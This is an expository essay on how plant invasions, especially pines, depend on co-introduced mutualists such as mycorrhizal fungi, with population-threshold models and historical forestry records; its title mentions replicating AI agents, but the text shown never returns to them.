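# Co-introduced mutualists as a precondition for plant invasions, and the comparison with replicating AI agents

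## When a plant needs a partner before it can spread

Many plants that people carry to new regions cannot live there without a partner species. Pines are the best-known case. Their partners are ectomycorrhizal fungi, which sheathe the roots of pines and some other trees and supply soil nutrients in exchange for sugar. A pine seed may well germinate in soil without a compatible fungus, but the seedling takes up nutrients poorly. Without extra water and fertiliser, it rarely survives beyond a year or two, according to *A single ectomycorrhizal fungal species can enable a Pinus invasion* (Hayward, Horton and colleagues, 2015). The whole pine family needs these fungi to thrive, according to *Exotic Mammals Disperse Exotic Fungi That Promote Invasion by Exotic Trees* (Nuñez, Hayward and colleagues, 2013), and the fungi native to regions without pines often do not suit pines.

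A mutualist is a species that benefits another and benefits in return, and most plants have several. *The role of mycorrhizal fungi in plant invasions* (Dickie and Smaill, 2019) reports that 94% of plants rely on root fungi for normal growth. Many plants also rely on insects to move their pollen, on birds or mammals to move their seeds, or on bacteria to supply nitrogen. When people ship a plant to another continent, some of these partners stay behind. Some arrive later, by accident or because a forester brings them, and in some cases a plant that had not spread for years then began to. The lack of a partner sometimes explains the delay, but showing this takes a good deal of evidence.

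### From transport to spread

Ecologists divide an invasion into stages, and a plant can fail at any of them. After people transport it to a new region, the plant must establish (survive and grow), reproduce and spread. It is naturalised if it forms self-sustaining populations there, and invasive if it also spreads, without further human help, well beyond the places where it was introduced. Most plants never become invasive. In New Zealand, Dickie and Smaill count more than 24,000 alien plant species that have established and somewhat more than 2,500 that have become invasive.

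*Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis* (Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways a plant can lose a partner when it moves to a new region. People may not bring the partner, which quarantine laws make likely. The partner may arrive but fail to cope with the climate, predators or diseases there, or its small founding population may die out by chance. The form in which the plant travels also affects which partners come with it. A living sapling brings soil and root fungi, while clean seed usually brings neither, although some grasses carry an internal fungus that passes to the next generation.

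Root partners matter most during establishment. Besides fungi, they include rhizobia, bacteria that live in the roots of legumes and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Moles and colleagues cite a study of the legume *Medicago polymorpha* in which shoot mass was dramatically lower when one such bacterium was absent.

Pollinators matter later, when the plant reproduces. Without the tiny wasps that pollinate it, a fig tree can grow to full size but leave no seedlings. *Ficus rubiginosa* has five species of pollinating wasp in its native Australia and one in the northern hemisphere. For a fig, having one pollinator instead of none presumably matters far more than having five instead of one. Plants that pollinate themselves, or whose flowers suit almost any bee, don't depend on a specific pollinator in this way.

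Seed-carrying animals affect the last stage. Where they are missing, seedlings come up close to the parent plant, and competition, disease and seed-eating animals kill more of them. Pines mostly do without such animals because wind carries their seeds, but they need their fungi again at this stage. Seeds and fungal spores travel separately, often by different means, so a seed that lands somewhere new may not find a fungus there. On Isla Victoria, in an Argentine lake, people planted about 135 species of exotic tree between 1910 and the late 1930s. Several have begun to colonise the native forest, but all remain close to the old plantations. Nuñez and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of compatible fungi farther out, and they also name grazing, climate, seed predation, the number of seeds arriving and competition from local plants.

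### How much a plant depends on its partner, and on which one

A plant is an obligate mutualist if it cannot complete its life cycle without its partner, and a facultative one if it can, though often less well. This definition is hard to apply, so for root fungi, researchers who work with large databases rely on records instead. *Mycorrhizal strategy of non-native plants varies with biome and disturbance* (Cazzaniga, Lauber and colleagues, 2026) counts a plant as facultative if botanists have found it both with and without its fungi. Such records don't establish that the plant can complete its life cycle alone, because a plant found without fungi in one sample might still need them to set seed in the wild. The classification also depends on how often a species has been sampled. *The emerging science of linked plant–fungal invasions* (Dickie, Bufford and colleagues, 2017) points out, about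 an earlier European study, that the more often a species has been examined, the more likely it is to have been found in both states, and that a species with a single record cannot be classed as facultative.

How much a plant depends on its partner also varies with conditions. Rich soil reduces what a plant gains from its fungi, so a pine without them can survive in a fertilised nursery bed but would die on a hillside. "Obligate" therefore means that the plant needs its partner under the conditions in which it would have to spread.

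Specificity, the narrowness of the range of partners a plant can use, is easily confused with dependence. A plant may be unable to live without a root fungus and still never lack one, because nearly any fungus of the right type will do. This is roughly true of the many plants that use arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live inside the roots of most land plants and are mostly unspecialised. A plant is likely to struggle to spread when it needs a partner badly and only a few partners are suitable. Orchids are the standard example. They make up about 9% of plant diversity but only 0.1% of the invasive land plants in a European database that Dickie and colleagues cite, and the few orchids that do invade accept an unusually broad range of fungi.

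Even a plant that can use widespread fungi may lack a partner in some places. Tussock hawkweed, a small yellow-flowered weed, uses arbuscular fungi and finds them almost anywhere. Dickie and Smaill point out that it may not find them in New Zealand's mountain beech forests, because the beeches do not host fungi of that type and hardly anything else grows there. A list of "partner-dependent species" would not show this, because whether a partner is scarce depends on both the plant and the landscape.

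### Four ways round the problem

Partner limitation occurs when a plant survives, reproduces or spreads less because its partners are too scarce. Dickie and colleagues describe four ways an introduced plant can escape it.

The simplest way for a plant to spread without a partner is not to need one. Plants of the cabbage family, for instance, form no partnerships with root fungi, and some other plants may evolve to depend less on their fungi after they arrive. Similarly, plants that self-pollinate can reproduce without pollinators.

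A plant can also form a working partnership with a species with which it shares no evolutionary history, which biologists call ecological fitting. Native fungi make up most of the root partners of eucalypts planted in the Seychelles, and even of pines planted in Iran. *Co-introduction vs ecological fitting as pathways to the establishment of effective mutualisms* (2017) applies the term to legumes that partner with rhizobia already in the soil, and suggests that such invasions may do less damage at first and build up over a longer period. The new partner can also be an introduced species. In New Zealand, eucalypts from Australia grow with the fly agaric, a red-capped mushroom from Europe.

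The plant may instead use a cosmopolitan partner, one that already lived in the new region. Dickie and colleagues prefer the word "familiar", since the partner only has to be native to both regions, not the whole world. Examples include many arbuscular fungi and the hawkmoth that pollinates the lily *Lilium formosanum*.

The plant's remaining option is to invade with its old partner. This requires co-introduction, the transport of plant and partner to the same new region, followed by co-invasion, in which both spread. The two can arrive at quite different times, because some ectomycorrhizal fungi leave a spore bank, a store of dormant spores in the soil that can colonise roots years later. The pairing can also differ from the one in the plant's native range. The North American pine *Pinus contorta* has invaded New Zealand partly with European fungi, probably because earlier generations of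 pines came to the southern hemisphere by way of Britain.

The plant has to wait for somebody to import its partner only in this last case. But the same species can use more than one route. Douglas-fir in New Zealand grows with both imported fungi and some native ones, and *Pinus contorta* there has at least one familiar fungus on its roots besides the imported ones. Finding an imported fungus on an invading tree therefore doesn't show that the tree had no alternative.

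### Necessary, accelerating or incidental

Writers on invasions often say that a partner "facilitated", "promoted" or "drove" an invasion. Those verbs cover three different claims.

The partner may have been necessary for the invasion. When Hayward and colleagues say that fungi "enable" a pine invasion, they mean that the invading trees would not have established, and could not have invaded, without those fungi.

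Alternatively, the plant might have invaded without the partner, but later, more slowly or over a smaller area. Douglas-fir in New Zealand may be an example. Foresters deliberately added the fungus *Rhizopogon parksii* to their nurseries, and Dickie and colleagues think this may have made the tree much more invasive. But Douglas-fir can also form associations with native fungi, so it might have spread to some extent without *R. parksii*.

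A partner can also spread with a plant without helping it. The grass *Brachypodium sylvaticum* carries a fungus in its leaves that is a mutualist in the native range, where it defends the grass against enemies. The fungus has also reached the introduced range, where those enemies are missing. Dickie and colleagues report that the fungus does not benefit the grass there and that the interaction has become negative. Anyone who knew only that the two had spread together would wrongly conclude that the fungus had helped the grass invade.

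Four observations help to tell these claims apart.

| Observation | Partner necessary | Partner accelerating | Partner incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant's record before the partner arrived | No invasion, despite time and seed enough | Some spread, slow or patchy | Spread much as later |
| Plants kept without the partner | Die, or leave no offspring | Survive and reproduce, but less well | Do as well as others |
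| Partner supplied, all else equal | Plants recover and reproduce | Growth or seed set improves | No change |
| Spread afterwards | Begins | Speeds up | Carries on as before |

None of these is easy to obtain. Absence before arrival is the hardest to show for fungi, because most species have no scientific description and old records are thin. Mycologists first described some fungi from regions the fungi had invaded. A lack of records is therefore weak evidence that a fungus was absent, particularly when dormant spores can sit in the soil unseen. A delayed invasion can also have other causes. Eucalypts grew in Spain for a long time before they became invasive, and some researchers have suggested that late-arriving Australian fungi were responsible. The order of events fits that explanation, but by itself it would also fit a change in climate or land use, or the time the trees took to produce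 enough seed.

It is stronger evidence if plants fail without the partner, provided that they had everything else they needed. The plants themselves must do worse, because a partner can become scarcer without limiting them. Moles and colleagues cite, against their own hypothesis, a study of *Pinus ponderosa* in Argentina in which fungi colonised fewer of the roots farther from the plantations, but the seedlings showed no significant loss of growth or survival.

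The strongest single test of whether a plant needs a fungal partner is whether it recovers when given the fungus, but this is also the test that people most often run carelessly. Foresters have often supplied fungi by moving whole soil or leaf litter from one stand to another, and soil also contains nutrients, bacteria and dozens of other fungi. If the trees then recover, this shows only that something in the soil helped them. To show that the fungus was responsible, an experimenter has to add the fungus alone, or add the same material after sterilising it and find that the trees do not recover.

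Even a clear recovery in a pot is weak evidence about spread across a landscape. Dickie and colleagues complain that researchers have seldom followed the effects of fungi on individual plants through to the growth of whole populations. Without its partner, a plant may naturalise but never become invasive, in which case the partner is necessary for invasion but not for establishment. It therefore helps to specify what a partner is thought to be necessary for.

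It also helps to specify which partner the plant needed. A pine needs a compatible fungus, but not necessarily the one now on its roots, since another might have worked. Hayward and colleagues argue that a single fungal species can be enough for a pine invasion, but warn that not just any species would do. If a necessary partner was in the soil all along, its presence doesn't explain when the invasion began.

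Few cases have all four observations. According to C·I·B, a South African research centre for invasion biology, a 2014 review by Anna Traveset and David Richardson found that most of what ecologists know about mutualists in invasions comes from observation, and that the field needs more experiments. Evidence is scarcest for the most informative cases, the introduced plants that died out because they lacked a partner. They leave no population to survey, so comparisons of native and introduced populations include only the species that survived.

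Researchers disagree about how many introduced plants are held back, as pines have been, by a lack of partners. Richardson, Allsopp and colleagues (2000), in *Plant invasions*, judged that most find the partners they need without much trouble, with pines and figs among the exceptions. Moles and colleagues think that the loss of partners is far more common than this suggests, and that it would look even more common if unrecorded failures were counted.

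## Population models of a plant and its partner

Partner limitation could stop an invasion. A small plant population supports few partners, so most of its seedlings die without finding one, and the population stays small or dies out. A population model quantifies this cycle and shows what it takes to break out of it. The numbers in the worked examples below were chosen for easy calculation and don't come from real plants.

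### A threshold in the number of plants

In a model of an annual legume that cannot grow without rhizobia, b is the number of offspring each plant would leave if every seedling found a partner. The share of seedlings that do find one is M/(h + M), where M is the density of the partner in the soil and h is the density at which half the seedlings succeed. This share rises steeply while partners are rare and levels off once most seedlings have one. The formula accounts for how often seedlings find partners but ignores differences in partner quality. *Biotic interactions and plant invasions* (Mitchell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2006) gives some support for this simplification, citing findings that plant populations respond more to how often partners interact with them than to the benefit of each interaction.

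The partner's density, M, has two parts. The background supply, M0, is the density of partners that live on other hosts or freely in the soil, whether or not the introduced plant is there. Each introduced plant sustains k more partners, so M = M0 + kP when there are P plants per hectare. Legumes fit this model fairly well. According to *Invasive legumes can associate with many mutualists of native legumes*, legume seeds travel without rhizobia, and old root nodules release the bacteria into the soil, where they live independently until they meet another legume root.

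Multiplying the offspring per plant by the share that find a partner gives the growth of the population per generation:

R = b(M0 + kP) / (h + M0 + kP)

The plants increase if R is above 1, which happens when M0 + kP is greater than h/(b − 1). Solving for P gives the threshold:

P* = (h/(b − 1) − M0) / k

With b = 5, h = 100 and k = 1, the partner's density has to reach 25 before each plant replaces itself, because each plant has five seedlings and one in five succeeds at that density. If the soil supplies none of the partner, the plants have to sustain the full density of 25.

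| Background supply (M0) | Threshold (plants per hectare) | 20 founding plants over the next four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 17, 12, 6, 2 |
| 10 | 15 | 23, 29, 40, 67 |
| 25 | none | 31, 56, 124, 373 |

The same 20 plants die out in one soil and multiply in another. (The model leaves out crowding, which would eventually slow the growth in the lower two rows.)

P* is an Allee threshold, the density below which a population shrinks. The threshold makes extinction a stable state and sets the smallest founding population that can establish, as *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) explains. In simpler models, growth per head is fastest when a population is smallest, so even a handful of founders will increase. In practice, chance makes the threshold less sharp. Near it, a few more or fewer founders make a large difference to the risk of extinction, and a bad year can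 push an established population back below it. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) analyses such fluctuations and finds a class of populations whose persistence depends on their starting size, whereas populations that simply grow more slowly as they become denser generally either persist or die out whatever their starting size.

Much of the disagreement about partner limitation is in effect about M0, the background supply of partners. Mitchell and colleagues report that many partners are widespread and unspecialised. Where this is so, M0 may well exceed 25, and the number of founders then does not affect whether the population grows.

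The top row of the table assumes that the founding plants bring the partner with them. If they arrive as seed that doesn't carry the partner, in a region that lacks it, M and R are both zero however many seeds people sow. A large planting can therefore make up for a shortage of the partner, but not for its complete absence. The row also assumes that the partner increases as quickly as the plants do. If it takes years to build up in the soil, the outcome depends on the starting amount of each species, and 30 newly sown plants may fail where 30 old ones with plenty of the partner in the soil around them would not.

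Published models of two mutualists generally behave like this one. Hale and Valdovinos (2021), in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, reviewed about 90 years of these models and found the same pattern across very different levels of detail: the two species coexist stably at high density, and thresholds make them unstable at low density. Two species that cannot live without each other have a threshold if the benefits they exchange are strong, and die out from any starting density if the benefits are weak. One caption in the review switched these two cases, and *Correction to Ecological theory of mutualism* (2024) fixed it. The legume model also includes the weak case, because when b is 1 or less the population cannot grow, however many partners are supplied.

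*Self-organized vegetation patterns promote persistence of plant-pollinator mutualisms under environmental stress* (2025) also shows the effect of a background supply, in a plant–pollinator model. If the pollinators decline without the plants, the two species either coexist or collapse together, and below a minimum strength of mutualism they always collapse. If the pollinators can live without the plants, they may survive while the plants go extinct. If the pollinators grow fast enough on their own, the two species always coexist, and the strength of the mutualism affects only how abundant they are.

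Pines and their fungi may come closest to the case where each species needs the other. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* calls this a chicken-and-egg paradox, because perhaps neither can invade alone and it is unclear which allows the other to spread.

### Plants that sometimes manage alone

In the model so far, every seedling without a partner dies. Suppose instead that a fraction a of them survive. If s is the fraction of seedlings that find a partner, growth becomes R = b(s + a(1 − s)), which equals ab when there are no partners.

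If ab is greater than 1, the population grows from any starting density without the partner. The partner can speed up the invasion but is not a precondition for it. If ab is less than 1, the threshold remains but is lower, because the partner's density has to reach only h(1 − ab)/(b − 1). With b = 5, ab equals 1 when a = 0.2. If one lone seedling in ten survives (a = 0.1), the density needed falls from 25 to 12.5. If three in ten survive (a = 0.3), each plant leaves 1.5 offspring without any partners, and the threshold disappears.

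A partner that only speeds up population growth can still greatly change what people observe. Without the partner, at 1.5 offspring per plant, ten plants need 12 generations to become a thousand. With it, at five offspring per plant, they need three. For a tree with ten-year generations, that is 120 years against 30. After the first 50 years without the partner there would be about 76 trees, and a forester could easily conclude that the species was unable to spread.

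Modellers draw the line between obligate and facultative in the same place. *Pesticide Mediated Critical Transition in Plant-Pollinator Networks* (2023) defines a species as facultative if its growth rate without the partner is positive, and obligate if it is negative. This definition applies to populations, so it can differ from a botanist's judgement of a single plant. A plant with a = 0.1 occasionally completes its life cycle alone, so a botanist might well class it as facultative, but a population of such plants would die out without the partner.

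The difference matters for the framework in *Mycorrhizal Symbioses and Plant Invasions* (Pringle, Bever and colleagues, 2009), which predicts which plants can invade based on whether they need a root fungus, whether they need a particular one, and whether the fungus travels with them. The framework predicts no barrier for facultative plants, defined as those that can grow, develop and reproduce without the fungus. But a plant that meets this definition may not leave more than one surviving offspring without the fungus, so the prediction is safe only for plants with ab above 1.

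Competition can make a plant need a mutualist in order to invade. *Invasion waves in the presence of a mutualist* (Hrynkiv and Koshkin, 2017) models an invader that competes with a resident species while a mutualist shields it from part of the competition. The paper mentions fungi in the competition between saltcedar and cottonwood as a real example. If c is the strength of the competition and g is the shielding (the benefit per unit of mutualist times the mutualist's background density), the invader increases when rare only if c is less than 1 + g. Under the paper's conditions for a simple formula, the invader advances at a speed proportional to the square root of 1 − c/(1 + g).

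When g is 1, an invader facing a strong competitor (c = 1.5) can advance only with the mutualist's help. Against a weak competitor (c = 0.5), it advances either way, but about 22% faster with the mutualist. Whether the invader needs the mutualist therefore depends on the plants it competes with. The model cannot represent a region without the mutualist, because its equations require a background mutualist density above zero. It also has no Allee threshold, so the number of founding plants does not affect whether they increase.

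### Pollen in sparse populations

Plants that need pollinators can face a threshold even where pollinators are common. Isolated plants may attract few visits, and the visitors may bring pollen from other species. Ecologists call the resulting loss of seeds "pollen limitation".

*Keep the bees off the trees* (2024) models many plants and pollinators. Each species declines without its partners, and the benefit it receives from them shrinks when it becomes rare. Together these assumptions produce a critical population size, below which the species declines. Neither is enough alone. If the plant could increase without pollinators, for example, being rare would only slow its growth.

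An introduced plant also shares pollinators with its neighbours. *Pollinator foraging flexibility and coexistence of competing plants* (2016) models two competing plants that depend entirely on the same pollinator. A plant and the pollinator can persist together only if both start above critical densities, which the paper calls a mutualistic Allee effect. The pollinator's preference for the plant must also exceed a critical value. But a second plant can increase from very low numbers if the first already supports the pollinator and competition from the first is weak enough. This may help explain why few plants with unspecialised flowers seem to lack pollinators, though a neighbour that draws most of the visits could still leave an introduced plant with too little pollen.

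A plant with enough pollinators may still lack mates, because many plants reject their own pollen and pollen from close genetic matches. *A general stochastic model for sporophytic self-incompatibility* (2010) shows that when pollen is limiting, such a population can have a minimum size for survival that does not exist when pollen is plentiful. This minimum depends on the mix of mating types, and an evenly balanced population can survive at sizes where a lopsided one dies out. Adding pollinators would not fix a shortage of compatible plants, though the two shortages would look much alike in a count of seeds.

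### Distance from the source

A plant can also cross the threshold in one place and fail a short way off. Suppose that the partner comes only from an old plantation, and that the share of seedlings finding it falls with distance d as p0·exp(−d/L). Here p0 is the share at the plantation's edge, and L is the distance over which the share falls to about 37% of that. Assume again that seedlings without the partner die. Growth at distance d is then b·p0·exp(−d/L), and it drops to 1 at

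d = L·ln(b·p0)

With b = 5, p0 = 0.8 and L = 100 m, spread stops about 139 m from the plantation. If the partner travels ten times as far (L = 1,000 m), spread stops at about 1,386 m. Doubling b to ten offspring per plant, with L at 100 m, moves the limit only to 208 m. Anything that carries the partner farther, such as an animal that eats fungi and spreads their spores, can therefore matter more than a large seed crop.

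The limit stays fixed only while the plantation is the partner's sole source. If young trees at the edge begin to supply the partner, the limit is measured from them and the front advances. L is also hard to estimate, because a single organism may travel in several ways. *How might bacteriophages shape biological invasions?* reports that nodules release rhizobia into the soil next to the plant, dust storms carry the bacteria long distances, and people move them with soil or living roots. It adds that the dispersal of most symbiotic bacteria is poorly understood. One dust storm could start a colony far beyond any limit given by the exponential curve.

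Gaps in suitable habitat can have a similar effect. *Invasions in heterogeneous habitats in the presence of advection* (2012) modelled a population, not specifically of plants, spreading through alternating good and bad habitat. With an Allee effect, the invasion halts once the bad stretches approach a critical width, however large the good patches are, because too few individuals get across for the population to grow on the other side. Without an Allee effect, the speed of the invasion levels off as the patches get larger.

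The threshold also affects which plants determine how fast an invasion spreads. In a pulled invasion, the few plants at the front reproduce well enough to drive the spread. In a pushed invasion, they reproduce poorly, and the advance depends on seed from the denser stands behind them. Levine, Pachepsky and colleagues used this distinction in *Plant-soil feedbacks and invasive spread* to study annual plants that change the soil to their own advantage. If a plant already reproduces well at the front, a fungal partner that builds up only under dense stands may make those stands denser without speeding up the invasion.

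### What the models cannot settle

These models show that a shortage of partners could stop an invasion. Whether a shortage has stopped a particular invasion depends on b, h, k and M0, and the threshold is sensitive to all four. With no background supply, the threshold is 25 plants when b is 5, 50 when b is 3, and 10 when b is 11.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the share of seedlings that find a partner is M²/(h² + M²), which still equals one half when M = h but is lower than before when partners are rare. With b, h and k unchanged, the threshold doubles to 50. Aguilera (2011), in *The influence of soil community density on plant-soil feedbacks*, reached a similar conclusion from a model of two competing plants, each of which builds up its own soil community. She calls the relationship between the density of that community and plant growth an important unknown,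 and argues that finding a plant-soil feedback may not be enough to show that it caused an invasion.

A model also cannot show that real populations lie below their threshold. Parker concluded in 2001 that legume colonists may often fail where partners are scarce, according to *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management*. The models here agree for plants that depend heavily on rhizobia, but how often this happens depends on the soils in which legumes actually arrive. Even a record of failures would not prove that partners were scarce. *Symbiosis limits establishment of legumes outside their native range* offers two explanations for the poor establishment of legumes that rely on rhizobia. They may find too few compatible bacteria, or maintaining the partnership may make them weaker competitors. The second explanation corresponds to a low b in the model,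 and either can bring R below 1.

A lag before rapid growth is also ambiguous evidence that a plant lacked partners. If the legume model starts with 26 plants, one above the threshold, and no background supply, the population barely grows at first, then grows quickly and reaches nearly 200 after seven generations. A plant that never lacks a partner but increases by only a third in each generation also goes from 26 to nearly 200 in that time. The first and last counts alone can't distinguish the two cases, but a count after four generations would, because the partner-limited population would have about 37 plants and the other about 82. Even then, a shortage of mates could produce the same lag.

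## Historical records of plants that spread after their partners arrived

People have often tested a plant's dependence on its partner unintentionally. They planted a species where its partner was missing, and it failed or did not spread. Later, somebody introduced the partner or it arrived by accident. Comparing the years before and after its arrival gives only a rough experiment, because nobody held the weather, the soil or the number of plants constant, and in most places nobody recorded when the partner arrived.

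### Pines that failed until somebody brought soil

Foresters kept better records than most, probably because they lost money when a plantation died. In *Afforestation of treeless areas*, Mikola reported on a tour of 22 countries for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s. He wrote that in many countries, early attempts to introduce pines failed again and again until people brought in root fungi by one means or another.

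Foresters in Western Australia first tried pines in 1896. According to *Exotic Conifers in Western Australia*, a forestry paper from the late 1950s, the early decades brought mostly disappointment. The state's eucalypt forests are full of native ectomycorrhizal fungi, but foresters recognised soon after large-scale planting began in 1897 that pines needed imported fungi (Dunstan, Dell and Malajczuk 1998, *The diversity of ectomycorrhizal fungi associated with introduced Pinus spp*). In 1927, S. L. Kessell, a forester in the state, published an account of what his title called a "biological soil factor". For the first inoculation, foresters took soil from an old nursery or from under an existing shelterbelt of pines. In the 1920s they also crushed large numbers of fruiting bodies of the fungus *Rhizopogon luteolus* into nursery beds. By the late 1950s they routinely inoculated new nurseries.

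But the foresters had changed several other things in the meantime. They had learned that *Pinus radiata* would grow only on the better soils. *Pinus pinaster* suited the poor coastal sands, but they had found that only one of four or five strains did well. They had also begun spreading superphosphate and spraying young trees with zinc. *Exotic Conifers in Western Australia* treats inoculation as essential in the nursery, but says that soil factors, particularly available phosphorus, most often limited establishment. The state's record as a whole therefore doesn't show the effect of the fungi separately from that of the fertiliser.

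The two explanations are hard to tell apart even in a single seedling, because a pine or Douglas-fir without its fungi takes up little phosphorus and looks like one growing in poor soil. A nursery in western Oregon, within the native range of Douglas-fir, provided an unplanned test. Its seedlings were badly stunted and short of phosphorus, and they did not respond to fertiliser in their second season. Trappe and Strand, in *Mycorrhizal Deficiency in a Douglas-Fir Region Nursery*, found no ectomycorrhizal fungi on the roots and attributed this to long farming of the land, followed by levelling and fumigation. When they added soil from a nearby bed of seedlings that had the fungi, phosphorus uptake and growth rose significantly in the third season. Nutrients in the added soil probably don't explain the improvement, since fertiliser had already failed.

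### Pines that grew without inoculation

The soil that cured the Western Australian nurseries came from pines that had apparently grown without inoculation. In Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), people introduced pines in 1900 and raised several thriving plantations over the following decades, although foresters there did not begin inoculating or recognise why it mattered until 1928. Some foresters took such cases as evidence that pines do not need fungi.

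Mikola disagreed, because everyone who had looked closely at the roots of such trees had found fungi on them. He thought that most of these fungi had come with potted plants. European settlers had carried living pines and oaks to South Africa, Australia, New Zealand and Latin America two or three hundred years earlier, long before quarantine laws, and botanical gardens had also imported potted trees. Fungi could also have arrived as spores on seed, though nobody had proved it, and could have moved between nurseries on tools, tyres and shoes. The fungi were therefore already present in these places during the "before" period, so a pine that grew well then is little evidence of whether pines need them.

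Accounts of South Africa appear to conflict. Mikola reports that neither South Africa nor Chile ever had trouble from a lack of suitable fungi, but Richardson and colleagues cite R. J. Poynton's 1979 book on pines in southern Africa when discussing the early failures. Both could be right if fungi reached the old settlements with potted trees but were still missing elsewhere in the region, though this is a guess.

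Comparisons within one place avoid some of these problems. In a new nursery on the western side of Kilimanjaro, in Tanzania, nobody had inoculated the soil, but the fungi arrived on their own in a few spots. Seedlings in those spots turned green and grew quickly, and the green patches widened as the fungi spread. The seedlings shared the same beds, so differences in climate or seed can hardly explain the pattern.

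Cypresses provide a different check. They use the widespread arbuscular fungi, and African nursery instructions specifically told growers not to bother inoculating them. Mikola reports that cypress plantations succeeded in many countries where pine trials of the same period died for lack of fungi. If bad weather or careless planting had killed the pines, the cypresses should have suffered as well. (They might tolerate poor soil better than pines do, so the check isn't perfect.)

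Mikola was less certain that the right fungi had been completely absent. Some might have been inactive in the soil or poor partners. In a few places, acidifying the soil or adding organic matter produced mycorrhizas without inoculation. Foresters in the Soviet steppe concluded that fertiliser and moisture were enough, while studies on the American prairie strongly indicated that inoculation was needed.

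Depending on the climate, the same lack of fungi could look like outright failure or only a slow start. The worst failures came in regions with a marked dry season. Mikola suggested that a seedling there has to acquire its fungi before the first drought or die, whereas in a wetter climate it can survive until spores reach it.

### Ninety-three failures in Puerto Rico

Mikola found the most convincing evidence on remote islands such as Fiji, Trinidad and Puerto Rico, where fungi were least likely to have arrived unnoticed. Puerto Rico has no native pines, although it is in the northern hemisphere, and its foresters kept unusually detailed records of what they tried.

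The US Forest Service began planting pines in Puerto Rico in 1932. Briscoe (1959) reports in *Early Results of Mycorrhizal Inoculation of Pine in Puerto Rico* that over the next two decades it ran 93 studies with 27 species from the Americas, Europe and south-east Asia. Foresters planted on heavy clay and light sandy loam, near sea level and above 1,000 metres, in deep shade and in full sun. They tried nitrogen alone, minor elements and complete fertiliser. Some treatments kept seedlings alive longer, but every study ended in failure. In 1950, seedlings given fungi grew outstandingly well in the nursery but then died in the field, which Briscoe put down to poor handling.

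Encouraged by results in Trinidad, the foresters turned to fungi in 1955. They chose slash pines that had been in the field for two years, dug out the soil within a foot of each stem to a depth of four inches, mixed in a double handful of soil or decaying litter from pine stands in North Carolina, and put the soil back. Other trees received no added material, but the foresters dug out and replaced the soil around about half of them in the same way.

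By 1959, 17 of the 20 inoculated trees (85%) were alive, compared with 8 of the 22 others (36%). The inoculated survivors had grown more than 13 times as much as the other survivors. Digging did not explain the difference, because untreated trees grew only 20% taller over the four years where the foresters had disturbed the soil, and 70% taller where they had not.

In a further trial in 1958, the foresters flew in year-old seedlings from Mississippi and planted them at seven widely scattered places. Three months later nearly all the survivors had mycorrhizas, and survival ranged from 45% for slash pine on heavy soil to 90% for loblolly pine on light soil. In another in 1959, they treated seedbeds of *Pinus caribaea* with material from Maryland, and almost 98% of the potted seedlings survived the first period after planting out. By then, healthy pines were growing on 20 sites.

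Few forestry records offer better evidence than this, although nobody tested a sterilised batch of the imported material, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the fungi. Nutrients in the litter are an unlikely explanation, because two decades of fertiliser trials had already failed and a double handful of litter supplies few nutrients for a tree. The eight untreated trees that were still alive about six years after planting are harder to explain. They may have picked up fungi from their neighbours, or they may have been dying slowly. They do show that a pine can last longer without inoculation than the year or two that Hayward and colleagues give as usual.

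### Inoculation becomes routine

From the 1920s on, foresters in many countries worked out ways to supply the fungi, most of them using soil. East African nurseries in the 1950s mixed 10 to 20% pine soil into their pots. From about 1930, Indonesian foresters instead planted "mother trees" a metre apart in the nursery bed and set seedlings around them. The seedlings turned green as the fungi spread outward, and after two years the bed no longer needed mother trees. This method worked for *Pinus merkusii* even though soil from pine plantations had failed.

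Pure cultures would have given better evidence because they contain only the chosen fungus. Argentine researchers in the 1960s grew several fungal species in flasks and sent a mixture of three or four to new nurseries in treeless areas. But Mikola judged that this work had hardly passed the experimental stage, and results elsewhere were inconsistent. Most of the practical success of inoculation has therefore come from using soil and litter.

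New Zealand's foresters went through the same process with Douglas-fir. In 1939 R. J. Lawrence, a forest ranger, suspected that sickly stands near Nelson lacked suitable fungi, because most of the local nurseries did. He carried forest-floor material to them from a thriving stand at Hanmer Springs, and later helped run trials in Canterbury in which mixing litter into seedbeds improved the trees' growth. Dickie and Smaill describe a larger trial in Otago in the 1950s, in which examiners compared the roots of healthy and poor trees. They found that mycorrhizas were a key difference, and that whether a tree had them depended on which nursery had raised it. Foresters then added forest-floor material to a nursery that had produced poor stock, and its later crops acquired the fungi and grew well in the field.

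The Otago researchers traced the fault to a nursery and corrected it there, which makes their result more convincing than a general improvement over time would be. But the result concerns planted trees, and wild seedlings might eventually have found partners among the native fungi without the foresters' help.

Pines seem not to need a large set of imported fungi. Western Australia had 85,000 hectares of planted pine, but when Dunstan and colleagues surveyed pines across the south-west of the state in 1996 and 1997, they could identify only ten ectomycorrhizal species. Records from New Zealand, eastern Australia, South Africa and South America list between 30 and 55. Eight of the ten species also occurred in all of those regions. These counts depend on how thoroughly people have searched for mushrooms, and some common root fungi rarely produce any, so the gap between regions may be smaller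 than it appears.

### Why pines waited before they spread

All these records concern trees that people planted. A pine can grow well in a plantation for decades before its seedlings start to come up outside it, and ecologists disagree about why.

David Read, a British specialist in root fungi, argued in the 1990s that the fungi caused much of the delay. A plantation brings its fungi from the nursery, but the land around it has few or none. Once the fungi begin to fruit, they release spores, most of which land close by. Seeds that blow into the surrounding grassland fail at first because their roots find no partner. After enough years of fruiting, spores have built up in the soil farther out, and the same number of seeds produces many more living trees. In the legume model's terms, the background supply of partners, M0, rises slowly until it passes the level at which each tree replaces itself.

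Such a delay would occur even if fungi were plentiful from the start, because pines take years to produce cones and the first wild trees must mature before they add their own seed. Two or three generations could take several decades.

The area of planted pine also grew greatly. Dunstan and colleagues report that by the late 1990s it covered 1.5 million hectares in Chile, over a million in New Zealand, 800,000 in Australia and more than 700,000 in South Africa, most of it planted since the second half of the nineteenth century. More trees shed more seed in more places, including some where pines could always have grown. Disturbance is another possible cause. Fire or a change in grazing can open ground to seedlings, and the timing of such changes may be unrelated to fungi.

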